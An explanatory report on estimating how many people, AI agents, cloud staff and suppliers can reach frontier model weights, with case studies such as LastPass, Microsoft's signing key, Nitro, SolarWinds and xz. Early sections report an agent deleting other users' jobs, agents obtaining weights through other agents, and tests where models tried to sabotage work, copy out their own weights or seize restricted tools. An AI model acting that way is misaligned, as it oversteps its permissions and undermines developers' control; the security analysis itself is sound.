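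An AI agent without permission to read the weights still has effective access if it can get another agent to read and send them. Two employees could also do this together, but a request from one agent to another may look like ordinary work to both.

Pistillo and colleagues' definition of an insider gives a reasonable way to decide whether such an agent should count as an access holder, or only the people who control it. The definition requires authorized access and actions that can do damage, even by accident, so applying it to an AI doesn't require settling whether the AI has intentions. Pistillo and colleagues point out, however, that most US government rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so programs against insider threats may not cover AI models at all.

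One could count an agent as an actor in its own right when it has effective access to the weights, alone or through other agents, and enough freedom in how it carries out a task that a harmful action might not result from anyone's instruction or foreseeable mistake. A backup script has the access but not really the freedom, because any damage it does traces back to whoever wrote, changed or misconfigured it. An agent that can only run a fixed list of approved commands would probably not qualify either.

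The unmonitored agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster at Anthropic was at least close to having access to the weights without being on the list. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company can't confirm this because it has no record to check. Nothing suggests the employee using the agent wanted other people's jobs deleted.

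Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders. They are mainly concerned with government agencies, where AI models now run on classified networks and a military AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users. They support the comparison with tests in which models tried to sabotage work, copy out their own weights or gain access to restricted tools. They concede that behavior in tests designed to provoke it may not carry over to normal use. The tests are a good reason to apply insider precautions to agents, but not to count each agent as another employee.

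### A separate tally

An employee can start a hundred agents in an afternoon and have none by evening, so a combined count of people and agents would rise and fall with the workload even when the number of people and the security of the weights stayed the same. It would also include some access twice, because an agent working under an employee's permissions can reach only what the employee can, at least until it gets help from other agents.

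A hundred copies of a model are also much less independent than a hundred people. Suppose each of 100 employees independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a model has a flaw that would make any copy leak the weights. The chance of a leak is then 0.1%, whether the company runs one copy or a hundred.

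Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies of a model get different tasks and read different documents, so a rare failure has more chances to occur among a hundred copies than in one. Clinton reports that several narrowly focused review agents work better than one general reviewer, partly because they don't share biases and blind spots. If so, the setup around a model makes its copies more independent than their identical weights would suggest. But no one knows by how much, and multiplying the number of agents by a fixed chance of a leak would hide that uncertainty.

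The remedies also differ. A company can interview an employee and the law can punish one, but neither is possible with an agent. The company can instead record everything an agent does, withdraw a permission from every copy at once, or replace the model. Clinton says that Anthropic logs every automated approval, tool call and message between agents and treats its agents as a new type of insider threat. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of each model in the setting where it will work, followed by continuous monitoring.

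The danger of counting AI agents separately from people is that everyone will quote the human count and forget the other. Yet in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked frameworks for managing AI agents' permissions third in importance among all AI security priorities. An estimate of leakage should give both counts side by side and not treat a missing agent count as zero.

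For the second tally, a sensible unit is a model together with a set of permissions, however many copies are running. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a similar recommendation for a broader purpose: developers should inventory all the models they use internally, including versions without safeguards, and assess what access each has to internal systems such as the training infrastructure. In a tally of access to weights, each entry would also need to name the other agents that the agent can send requests to and the people who can instruct it, because those people belong in the human count if the agent has effective access. The entry for the agent that investigated faults would have listed three harmless permissions and the ability to send requests to an agent that could write code.

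## Do backups and leftover copies add people?

The administrators, engineers and AI agents described so far reach the weights in the systems where the developer uses them. A developer usually has other copies too, and different people look after those. Someone with no access to the training cluster may still be able to restore last month's backup, which would be just as useful to a thief.

Counting access holders therefore means listing the people who can reach each copy, then merging the lists so that each person is counted once. Suppose 20 researchers can copy the main weights, and five backup operators from another department can restore the backup. That makes 25 people. One of the researchers then puts a copy in a shared folder for a quick test and forgets about it. All 300 people in the research department, including the original 20, can open the folder, so the total rises to 305. If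 the company cuts its list of researchers to ten, the total stays at 305, because the ten who were removed can still open the folder. Deleting the forgotten copy instead would bring the total back to 25 without removing anyone from the list.

Most of the 300 people don't know the folder contains weights, so each is less likely to steal them than a researcher who works with the model every day. But an intruder who took over any of the 300 accounts might well search for very large files, and that search would find the copy.

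### What the other copies are

A developer may have at least seven kinds of extra copies of the weights, not counting those on inference servers in cloud providers' buildings. The middle column lists the people typically involved, but companies divide the work differently.

| Copy | Who can usually reach it | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | The training team and the people who run its storage | Late ones are about as good as the finished model |
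| Disaster-recovery backups, kept far from the original in case of fire or accidental deletion | Backup operators and administrators of a separate cloud account | The full model, often encrypted |
| Storage snapshots, which record a whole disk at one moment | Storage administrators | Whatever was on the disk, including files that staff have since deleted |
| Compressed or fine-tuned versions | Engineers who serve the model, and product teams | A smaller file that works nearly as well, or a specialized model |
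| Retired models | Whoever looks after the archive | An older model with all its abilities |
| Memory dumps, which a computer writes after a crash so that engineers can find the fault | Engineers who investigate crashes | Possibly weights, but often only part of a model |
| Discarded disks | Data center technicians and disposal firms | Fragments, or a full model from a backup drive |

Snapshots are easy to overlook because storage systems can make them automatically. An administrator who can create a new disk from a snapshot can often read everything on it, regardless of the original files' permissions. If the company deleted a researcher's copy in March, a snapshot from February may still contain it.

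Some of these copies are incomplete. A fine-tuned version may consist only of a small file of adjustments, which is useless without the original model. Large models run on many chips at once, so a dump from one machine may contain only that machine's share of the weights. Large storage systems also spread each file over many disks. People who can reach only such fragments shouldn't count as access holders unless they can collect enough of them to make a usable model.

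### Copies that nobody tracks

The forgotten files and "temporary" copies that RAND warns about are harder to count than backups. A backup normally has an operator who can say who else has access to it, but an accidental copy may not.

RAND's examples come from outside AI. Someone stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. Attackers got Uber user data from database backups in a less secure environment than the one serving customers. Neither the thief nor the attackers needed access to the main database.

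At Security Level 2, the RAND report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Caps on the number of authorized people come one level higher. That order makes sense because a rule that only 20 people may make copies achieves little if older copies remain elsewhere. RAND warns that one less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defense.

Because model weights are large, a security team can look for leftover copies by scanning the company's servers for unusually large files. A scan could miss a copy that someone had split into small pieces, and it would miss one on a disconnected disk.

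### What encryption changes

A storage system can encrypt its disks automatically and decrypt the files for any user with permission to read them. This protects the data on a discarded disk but doesn't reduce the number of people who can get the weights by logging in. Encryption reduces that number only when the backup operators can't get the key.

A thief who copies an encrypted backup also needs the key to read it. Suppose six people can copy the backup, four can obtain the key, and one of them can do both. That person can take the weights alone. Each of the other five who can copy the backup needs help from one of the other three who can obtain the key, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 possible pairs. Each pair is a **minimal coalition**, a group that can obtain the weights only if every member takes part.

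A useful count for this arrangement reports both the one person who can act alone and the 15 pairs, drawn from eight others, who can act together. A single total of "nine access holders" would make the arrangement look as dangerous as one in which any of the nine could act alone, while a count of "one" would leave out the pairs.

Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may have individuals with access to all the relevant encryption keys, for emergencies or for administrative or legal reasons. Some of them work in legal departments, which RAND worries may know less about technology and be easier to attack. A lawyer who has the key but no access to the backup would need help from someone with that access to get the weights.

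Someone can copy an encrypted backup now and get the key years later. Changing the key for future backups doesn't protect the copy already taken.

### Four key holders at LastPass

LastPass, a company that stores its customers' passwords, divided access to its backups in this way, but attackers still stole them in 2022. It ran its service from its own data centers and kept backups in Amazon's cloud storage, which its chief executive described as physically separate from the main systems (Toubba, 2022, *12-22-2022*).

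The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, later fined the company £1.2 million. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025), anyone who wanted to download the backups needed three things:

- an access key for the Amazon storage;
- the key that encrypted the storage, which LastPass kept, itself encrypted, among its source code;
- a further key to decrypt that one, which four senior engineers kept in their work password vaults.

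In August 2022 an attacker got into a LastPass software developer's laptop and copied 14 of the company's roughly 200 source code repositories, which contained the encrypted storage key. LastPass noticed the intrusion and replaced the Amazon access keys. It believed the storage key was still safe because four engineers kept the means of decrypting it elsewhere.

LastPass, quoted in Computer Weekly, said the attacker then "targeted one of the four DevOps engineers" with access to the decryption keys, through the engineer's home computer. The ICO had no proof that the same attacker was responsible for both intrusions. The computer ran an old version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music, with a flaw that its developer had fixed more than two years earlier.

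The attacker used this flaw to install software that recorded the engineer's master password. The engineer had linked a personal LastPass account to the work one, a common practice at the company, so one password opened both. The work vault contained the decryption key and an Amazon access key, which the attacker still needed. Between August 19 and September 22, the attacker copied the backups, including those of all customer vaults. The passwords in the vaults remained encrypted under each customer's master password, which LastPass never had.

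LastPass had separated its keys more carefully than many companies do. In a second notice, *03-01-2023*, Toubba (2023) acknowledged that the attacker had also obtained the separately stored key to another encrypted database. The separation failed because one engineer's vault contained two of the three things a thief needed. The engineers could probably also read the source code, in which case any of the four could have taken the backups alone. The developer with the hacked laptop had only one of the three things and would count only as part of a coalition.

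The total is probably higher than four. According to LastPass's statement, relayed by My TechDecisions, the decryption keys were also in the system that coordinated the backups. Anyone who could read that system's key store would add to the total, unless they were already among the four engineers.

Some of the people who may have had access to LastPass's backups worked for another company. When Amazon's monitoring raised an alarm on October 15, LastPass's security operations center couldn't confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it wrote to a mailing list for the people responsible for the cloud account. One was a LastPass director, and the rest worked for GoTo, a sister company. Confusion over who should investigate delayed the response until November 2. GoTo's staff evidently helped run the account, so anyone counting access holders would have had to check whether any of them could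 copy the encrypted backups.

Even so, the number of people with the decryption key was well below RAND's cap of 20 people who may copy a model's weights. That gave the attacker a short list of targets, and according to Toubba, information from the first intrusion helped to identify them. Keeping the group small would have worked better if LastPass had also kept its keys off home computers. LastPass didn't finish issuing company-owned mobile devices to all its staff until the end of 2024, under a policy that generally bans using personal devices for work.

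### Microsoft's missing signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US government panel that investigated major cyberattacks, explains that the group had obtained a signing key Microsoft created in 2016 and could use it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a separate flaw let it also open business and government accounts.

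Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but hadn't done so. Staff used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams got no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. A retired AI model's weights could similarly be left on a server long after the people who guarded them had moved on.

Microsoft never found a crash dump containing the key, although it wrote in September 2023 that the group had most probably found the key in one. The group could have read such a dump after breaking into the company's network in 2021. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that its statement was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly in March 2024. If a crash dump had contained the key, everyone with access to the dump would have had access to one of Microsoft's most powerful keys, probably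 without knowing it.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations, including an insider who stole the key at its creation and an attacker with a quantum computer. It had not established which was right when the board finished its review. The case is therefore evidence of how hard it can be, even for a company with Microsoft's resources, to work out years later where copies of a secret had been and who could read them. It does not prove that the key leaked through a crash dump.

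### Weights are much larger than keys

The LastPass and Microsoft cases are good evidence that people overlook copies and key holders, but weaker evidence of whether a thief could get a frontier model out. An encryption key is typically 32 bytes long, and a 1.5-terabyte model is about 47 billion times larger. An engineer could take a signing key found in a crash dump and leave almost no trace, while copying a whole model takes time and produces traffic that someone might notice.

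But a patient thief has an easier task. The LastPass attacker had 34 days, and taking 1.5 terabytes in that time requires only about 4 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. A limit on data leaving the training cluster would not stop this if the backup were in a separate cloud account with no such limit.

Companies also expose large amounts of data by mistake. RAND describes how Microsoft made 38 terabytes of confidential data public in 2023 through an access token that covered more files than intended. That is as much data as 25 models of 1.5 terabytes each. It included backups of employees' computers, which contained passwords and keys.

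Once an encrypted copy is outside the company, for instance on a backup drive at a storage firm, its large size no longer helps prevent theft. Anyone who has the drive needs only the 32-byte key to read the weights, so the key holders become the main people to count.

Stolen weights are also harder to deal with than stolen keys, because a developer can't invalidate a model that someone else is running. When Microsoft invalidated its stolen signing key on June 24, 2023, the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing for passwords.

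A developer can make its own encrypted backups useless by destroying every copy of the key. This removes everyone who could reach those backups from the count, wherever the disks are. It works only if nobody has a spare key or a way to recover one, and RAND's highest security level rules out key recovery. But without key recovery, a developer that accidentally loses the key also loses the backup.

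## Can a cloud provider's staff reach the weights?

The chips that run a model for customers need a readable copy of its weights, and those chips often belong to another company. When Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's servers, Amazon's technicians have physical access to the machines that hold the weights, and Amazon's engineers write the underlying software. Few of these employees, if any, would be on Anthropic's list of authorized people. Experts disagree about whether they could still get a usable copy, and the answer can change the count of people with access by thousands.

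### Who works on a rented server

Staff at a cloud provider can have three kinds of power over a server. Physical power means they can touch it. Logical power means they can send it commands or change its software. Organizational power means they can direct the people who have the other two.

Technicians have physical access to the servers because they replace broken parts, run cables and remove old disks. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes its access rules in *Nitro System security in context*. Only employees and contractors with a business need may enter its data centers, they must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the server floor, and AWS logs their access. A technician who carried a server out of the building would gain little, because memory loses its contents without power and the disks are normally encrypted. To get the weights, a thief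 has to attack the machine while it is running, which takes rare skills and some uninterrupted time.

The engineers who write host software and firmware (software built into the hardware) can control servers through that code. A hypervisor is a program that divides one physical server among several customers. Administrators of a typical commercial hypervisor have full access to the machine, as Liguori, an Amazon vice president, points out in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. They could read a customer's server memory from another continent. A change to shared host software can reach thousands of servers at once.

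A separate team runs the control plane, which AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes as the services that start and stop customers' machines and collect data on how they are running. This team has logical control over where a customer's software runs, even if it can't read that software's memory. A thief could use that control to send a model to a server set up to steal it.

Storage and key-management teams have control through software over the files on disk. Encryption stops storage staff who can't get the key from reading the weights, and AWS lets customers use keys they control. But the server still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a customer's own key protects the stored file much better than the running copy.

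Support staff usually have limited logical access. They answer customers' requests, can often see settings and error logs, and sometimes run commands to fix a fault. Some work for contractors, or in a different country from the data center.

Executives often have no login to the servers, but they have authority within the company. A vice president could send a team to a data center, have a server set aside for "testing", or change who approves exceptions to the rules. She would still need subordinates who were willing to help or didn't realize what they were helping with.

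### Where the weights are now

Anthropic also rents computing from companies besides Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Between May and October 2026, it signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Forlini's (2026) review of the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In August, it agreed to pay $10 billion over six years to Volta, a newly launched cloud startup, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026).

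These contracts are for computing and don't show which models run where. Some of the capacity won't exist for years. But any company that ends up serving Claude will need all or at least part of its weights.

Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease its own data centers so that it depends less on its competitors. Forlini reports that outside partners will supply the land, power and buildings, and manage the sites day to day. This would remove the cloud giants' executives from the count of people who can reach the weights at those sites. It might also remove their host software engineers, if Anthropic runs its own software on the bare machines. The count would still include technicians, but they would work for a different employer.

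OpenAI can also host its weights with more than one cloud provider. Microsoft is still its primary cloud partner, but under terms announced in April 2026, OpenAI can serve its products from any cloud. Quartz (2026) notes that Amazon and Google can therefore host its models, and that OpenAI has a $50 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

Hosting a model doesn't give a cloud provider any right to its weights, but a license can. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* confirms that Microsoft has a license, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032". Microsoft could make little use of such a license without the weights, so some of its staff presumably have permission to handle them. Copying an OpenAI model from one Microsoft server to another may be part of a Microsoft engineer's job. Microsoft also hosts Claude, but an engineer there who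 copied it in the same way would probably cause a security incident.

Google hosts Gemini itself, so the data center staff who work near the machines running it are employees of its developer. When Google's staff work near machines running Claude, they are outsiders to Anthropic.

### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case, in November 2025, that a determined host could take Claude's weights has three steps:

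1. **The weights are in ordinary data centers.** Customers can use Claude in many of the regions where Amazon and Google sell cloud services, and Microsoft had just joined them. Habryka inferred that copies sit in a large number of normal buildings, without the extra precautions of the clouds that hold government secrets.
2. **An executive could arrange physical access.** With a senior executive's backing, a team could alter the entry logs, or redirect a new Claude server to a machine of its choosing. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to have its own cameras in these buildings, or entry records that the host couldn't falsify.
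3. **Physical access defeats most protections.** The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs. A competent team could make the machine write its memory to a disk, or read the data as they pass between memory and processor.

The inference that copies are in many ordinary data centers is the safest of the three, since a cloud region normally serves its customers from its own machines. The claim about physical access rests partly on an Anthropic paper that set out what data centers would need to run models without the host being able to see the weights. Most of those measures were not standard practice at the time, and Habryka took the paper as an admission that Anthropic's hosts lacked them. That's a reasonable guess, but a company can call for an industry-wide improvement that it has already secured for itself in a private contract. Habryka acknowledged this possibility,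 and offered to bet at 2:1 odds that an independent expert would side with him.

Another participant asked which attack Habryka had in mind, and why the cloud providers' existing safeguards wouldn't stop it, given that they also run top-secret clouds for the US government. Habryka answered that Claude runs in the providers' normal data centers, not in the top-secret clouds. He added that nobody he had talked to in computer security thought a normal data center could protect data in memory from the executives who run it.

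Even if he was right, no single person in his scenario has effective access. The executive can't extract the data, the hardware specialists can't get into the building without a reason, and somebody has to keep the missing or modified server from attracting attention. The attack would probably take at least three or four people. If the host has divided the model among several servers, they would have to repeat the attack on each one.

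### What it would cost to get caught

The most common reply to Habryka was that no cloud company would dare steal the weights. Stealing trade secrets is a crime in the United States, and the victim can also sue. The entrepreneur Max Hodak argued that executives would go to prison and Microsoft would suffer permanent damage. He thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft has a team attacking its own American customers.

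Habryka agreed that a theft was unlikely, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it. He cited Volkswagen as a precedent, which cheated on emissions tests for years, at enormous eventual cost, even though it had much less to gain than these companies would from a theft.

He also described a case in which theft would be profitable. If 30% of a company's market value depends on having the best model, and a stolen model raises its chance of having the best one by ten percentage points, the theft is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the company gains on average unless getting caught would cost it more than 30% of its value. This calculation leaves out the prison time executives would risk, even though most of the gain would go to shareholders. It also leaves out the hosts' interest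 in Anthropic's success. All three big cloud companies have invested heavily in Anthropic and use its models.

The consequences of getting caught deter companies much more than they deter spies. A technician working for a foreign government doesn't care about Microsoft's share price and may plan to leave the country. But he has no executive to alter the logs for him. Rogue employees and rogue companies are therefore separate problems, and the main technical reply to Habryka deals with only one of them.

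### Amazon's claim and the NCC Group's review

That reply came from a participant who cited AWS's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, as an example of what any competent cloud company does. Nitro, launched in 2017, moved most of a hypervisor's work onto separate cards and left no way for anyone to log in to the underlying server. Engineers doing maintenance can only send requests from a restricted list. The system checks and logs each request, and none of the requests gives access to customers' data. AWS says this holds even for operators "with the highest privileges". If that's true, no host software administrator at Amazon can read customers' memory.

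AWS hired the NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, to review the claim in late 2022. The reviewers agreed with all seven statements AWS had asked them to assess, including that no employee can log in to a host or install code directly on one, and that no maintenance request can reach customer content.

In *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of their review, Redford and Kuan (2023) found that the design has no break-glass account or other emergency procedure for getting around its restrictions. AWS accepts that it will sometimes lose a server that its engineers could have rescued by logging in. It also limits how many machines an operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. The reviewers also judged that a rogue Nitro developer could not slip unauthorized functions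 into the system.

The review is good evidence about Nitro's design but weaker evidence about the servers AWS runs. The reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and read internal documents on an AWS computer without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing and didn't assess the hypervisor, the firmware or the Nitro cards themselves. They wrote that they couldn't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them, or for whether AWS had built the system as designed.

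**Physical attack** was outside the review. Redford and Kuan excluded the buildings and their physical security, and either excluded Nitro's resistance to physical attack or left it to another study. The review therefore neither supports nor refutes Habryka's claim about what a team with physical access to a running server could do. AWS claims some protection against physical attacks. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says a security chip defends against them and against unauthorized firmware changes. AWS also encrypts the memory of some servers, which an older AWS post, *Confidential computing*, describes as an additional defense against physical attacks on memory. The servers listed in that post all use general-purpose processors.

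The NCC Group's review doesn't mention **AI accelerators**, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. AWS extended its claim to them in April 2024, saying that no employee can access data that customers send to an accelerator or GPU (AWSInsider, 2024). AWS said this covers its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several kinds of GPU server. It listed model weights among the data the operator must be unable to reach. Wilson repeats the claim and adds that AWS's service terms now include restrictions on operators, so a customer could presumably sue over a breach.

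Accelerators might be harder to attack physically than ordinary servers, because many have their memory in the same package as the processor, with no exposed wires to tap. But the weights usually pass through the server's main memory on their way to the accelerator, and a thief could intercept them there.

AWS has commissioned or produced more evidence since 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) is another design review, covering operators' access to customer content in Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes. In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine with 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof that, among other things, no information can leak from one customer's virtual machine to another's. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than an interview, but it concerns what the software does on working hardware, so it doesn't cover someone reading the memory with a probe.

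The rules that stop one rogue engineer depend on colleagues who review changes and on a service that installs only signed software. If executives decided to spy on a customer, they could order those colleagues to approve a change. Redford and Kuan say their findings give no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether AWS chooses them or is forced into them. Such a change would involve more people than one engineer acting alone, leave records that a court could demand, and break the service terms. But Nitro's design can't rule it out, because the people who maintain Nitro would be the ones making the change.

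So the Nitro evidence is a good reason to think that very few Amazon employees, if any, could take the weights alone. We can infer little from it about what Amazon could do as a company, and nothing about Microsoft, SpaceX or a startup that launched last summer.

### The Pentagon's digital escorts

A customer may not know who maintains its cloud. In July 2025 ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom, revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The systems held data ranked just below classified, including material that directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle such data.

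Microsoft got around this rule by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. An engineer in China would file a request, meet an escort on a video call, and send the commands for the repair. The escort then pasted them into the government's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of these interactions a month. It had advertised the job at $18 an hour and up, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills "nice to have".

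Many escorts couldn't understand what they were pasting. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that escorts "would have no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Microsoft said that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that an internal review process called Lockbox checked requests for danger. ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had attacked the government, though it would be hard to know whether they had.

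The engineer had no login but could change the system through an escort, who had no expertise and did not need to know what the change was for. A count based on permissions would include the 50 escorts but leave out the engineers in China, who decided what the escorts typed.

The Defense Department was about as demanding as a cloud customer can be. It had written rules on citizenship, a government program had approved Microsoft's cloud, and an outside auditor had checked it. Yet John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, hadn't heard of the escorts, and the department's IT agency struggled to find anyone who had. Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan it had submitted to the department, which ProPublica later obtained, didn't mention operations in China or foreign engineers.

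Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems. It wouldn't say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them, or whether it would keep using escorts. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, its cloud for other government customers. In September 2025 the Defense Department banned all its cloud vendors from using staff based in China on its systems and ordered them to keep records of any maintenance by foreign engineers, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

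None of this shows that engineers in China, or anywhere else, can reach the weights of Claude or GPT. The escorts worked on government systems, and a frontier developer understands cloud software far better than most customers do and may have negotiated stricter terms. But the Pentagon's experience gives reason to doubt any developer's count of the cloud staff who can reach its weights, unless the cloud providers supplied the names or job roles. It also weakens the idea that Nitro is representative of all competent cloud companies, because escorts would have had much less to do on a system with no operator access.

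### How many people is that?

The ranges below are rough estimates for a developer in Anthropic's position, with weights at about five hosts. The multiplications use assumed numbers, and no host appears to have published a figure to check the ranges against.

| Definition of access | Estimated number of host staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized access | 0 to 100 | A host that only rents out servers needs nobody with this permission. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of partners' staff had it |
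| Effective access, acting alone | 0 to 50 | Nobody at a host whose system works as AWS describes; up to ten host software engineers at each host if none does |
| Effective access, acting with a few others | 100 to 1,000 | 20 to 200 people at each host with the necessary hardware skills, control of host software, or authority over both. Habryka's guess was hundreds, or perhaps only tens |
| Any physical or logical access to the machines, whether or not it would yield the weights | 1,000 to 5,000 | 30 to 100 data centers, with 30 to 50 people allowed on the server floor of each |

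The estimate for small groups leaves out most technicians because a conspiracy could easily replace them. People who can extract weights from a running server, or order others to look away, are harder to replace. A strict count of everyone who might belong to some minimal coalition would include every technician, since any of them could open a door for a thief, and would come close to the figure in the bottom row. If a developer could persuade its hosts to disclose only one number, the most useful would be the number of people in the roles that are harder to replace.

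OpenAI's figures would differ mainly in the top row. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models under its own license, so more than 100 of its staff could well have permission to handle the weights, and Microsoft decides who they are.

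## Do suppliers, contractors and outside partners count?

People outside both the developer and its cloud provider write some of the software on the machines that hold the weights. A typical AI server runs a chip maker's driver, firmware from several component makers, a security company's monitoring program and many open-source libraries. The people who write this code have no account at the developer and usually can't tell which models are on the same machines. Some of them could still reach the weights because the developer regularly installs new code from them.

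Other outsiders get closer to the weights. Contractors repair data centers, reset passwords, label training data and test unreleased models, and a few partners receive a full copy of the weights. Some of these groups are so large that including or excluding them can change the total more than any choice about which of the developer's own staff to count.

### How an update reaches the weights

A driver is the program that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware, such as the chip that runs a model. When the chip maker changes a driver, its engineers edit the source code, a build system turns the code into a finished program, and the company adds a digital signature and publishes the result. The developer's machines check the signature before they install the new version. A valid signature proves that the program came from the chip maker and hasn't been altered since, but not that it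 is harmless.

Drivers usually run with the operating system's highest privileges, and the driver of an AI chip controls the transfer of data into the chip's memory. The weights have to make that journey every time a model starts. A malicious driver could copy them on the way, although nobody at the chip maker had ever logged in to the developer's systems. (Chip makers have another kind of power in confidential computing, where customers rely on them to vouch for the hardware.)

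Firmware updates work much the same way, and few customers can inspect them. Security companies update their monitoring programs even more often, since new attacks appear every day. In July 2024 one of them, CrowdStrike, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The fault was accidental, but a malicious employee who controlled the same update channel could have reached the same machines.

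An open-source library needs no special privileges to reach the weights, because the training program that loads it can normally read them already. The person who publishes new versions of the library may be a volunteer with a personal account on a public website.

All of these routes let a supplier's code read the weights, but a thief also has to get them out. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of the security effort it began in April 2026. A malicious driver in such a cluster could read the weights but couldn't send them out unless it found a permitted connection or an insider helped. So under good network rules, a supplier's engineer is more likely to be part of a minimal coalition than to have effective access alone. Inference servers are harder to seal than training clusters because they constantly have to send answers to customers.

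### SolarWinds, xz and LiteLLM

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that customers use to monitor their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the company's systems by September 2019, and that autumn they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. In early 2020 they installed a program on the build system that replaced one source file with a malicious version whenever the system built Orion. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to customers as a normal update.

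SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the hackers' code. The hackers then chose which of them to exploit. The White House later put the number at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those who received the code. That ratio shouldn't reassure an AI developer, because the hackers were looking for valuable secrets and a company with frontier weights would probably be near the top of such a list. Microsoft was among the companies they exploited, and they viewed some of its source code.

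The attack on xz, a free compression tool found on most Linux systems, needed only one account. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code for about two years, while other accounts, possibly fake, pressed Collin to share control, which he eventually did. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems.

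Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later because logins on his test machine took half a second longer than they should. By then the code had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and there are no known victims. If he hadn't investigated the delay, the backdoor would probably have spread to a large share of the world's servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a team.

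A more recent case involved LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program send queries to many companies' models. Attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process, and through it obtained the project's publishing credential. In March 2026 they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which searched each computer they ran on for passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers. The website that distributes the library removed the malicious versions within hours. Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train models for several leading labs, said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

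Some suppliers run no code near a model but hold credentials that could help an attacker reach one. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes an attack on Drift, a sales chatbot made by the company Salesloft. In August 2025, thieves stole the tokens that Drift used to log in to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records about their clients. The thieves copied large amounts of data and searched it for more credentials, including access keys for Amazon's cloud. A chatbot supplier would count among those who can reach a model's weights only if someone had pasted a powerful key into a customer record, which a developer can't easily rule out.

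### People or organizations?

The simplest way to count suppliers is to add up their employees. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run large models, had about 36,000 at the start of 2025, and CrowdStrike had about 10,000. If a developer used both companies' products, this method would add about 46,000 people to a count that might otherwise be in the hundreds.

Counting every Nvidia employee as having effective access would be inconsistent with how we treat the developer's own staff. Attackers often start with someone unimportant and work their way in, as they did at Twitter and LastPass, so any Nvidia employee with a weak password could be the first step toward a malicious driver. But a hacker could also start with the developer's sales staff, and that alone doesn't give them effective access.

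The alternative is to count each supplier as one organization, and then count how many of its people could get malicious code into a release without a colleague's help. Suppose 30 companies supply privileged code, they average 3,000 employees each, and five people at each company could do this. Counting all employees gives 90,000, counting only the people who could act alone gives 150, and counting organizations gives 30.

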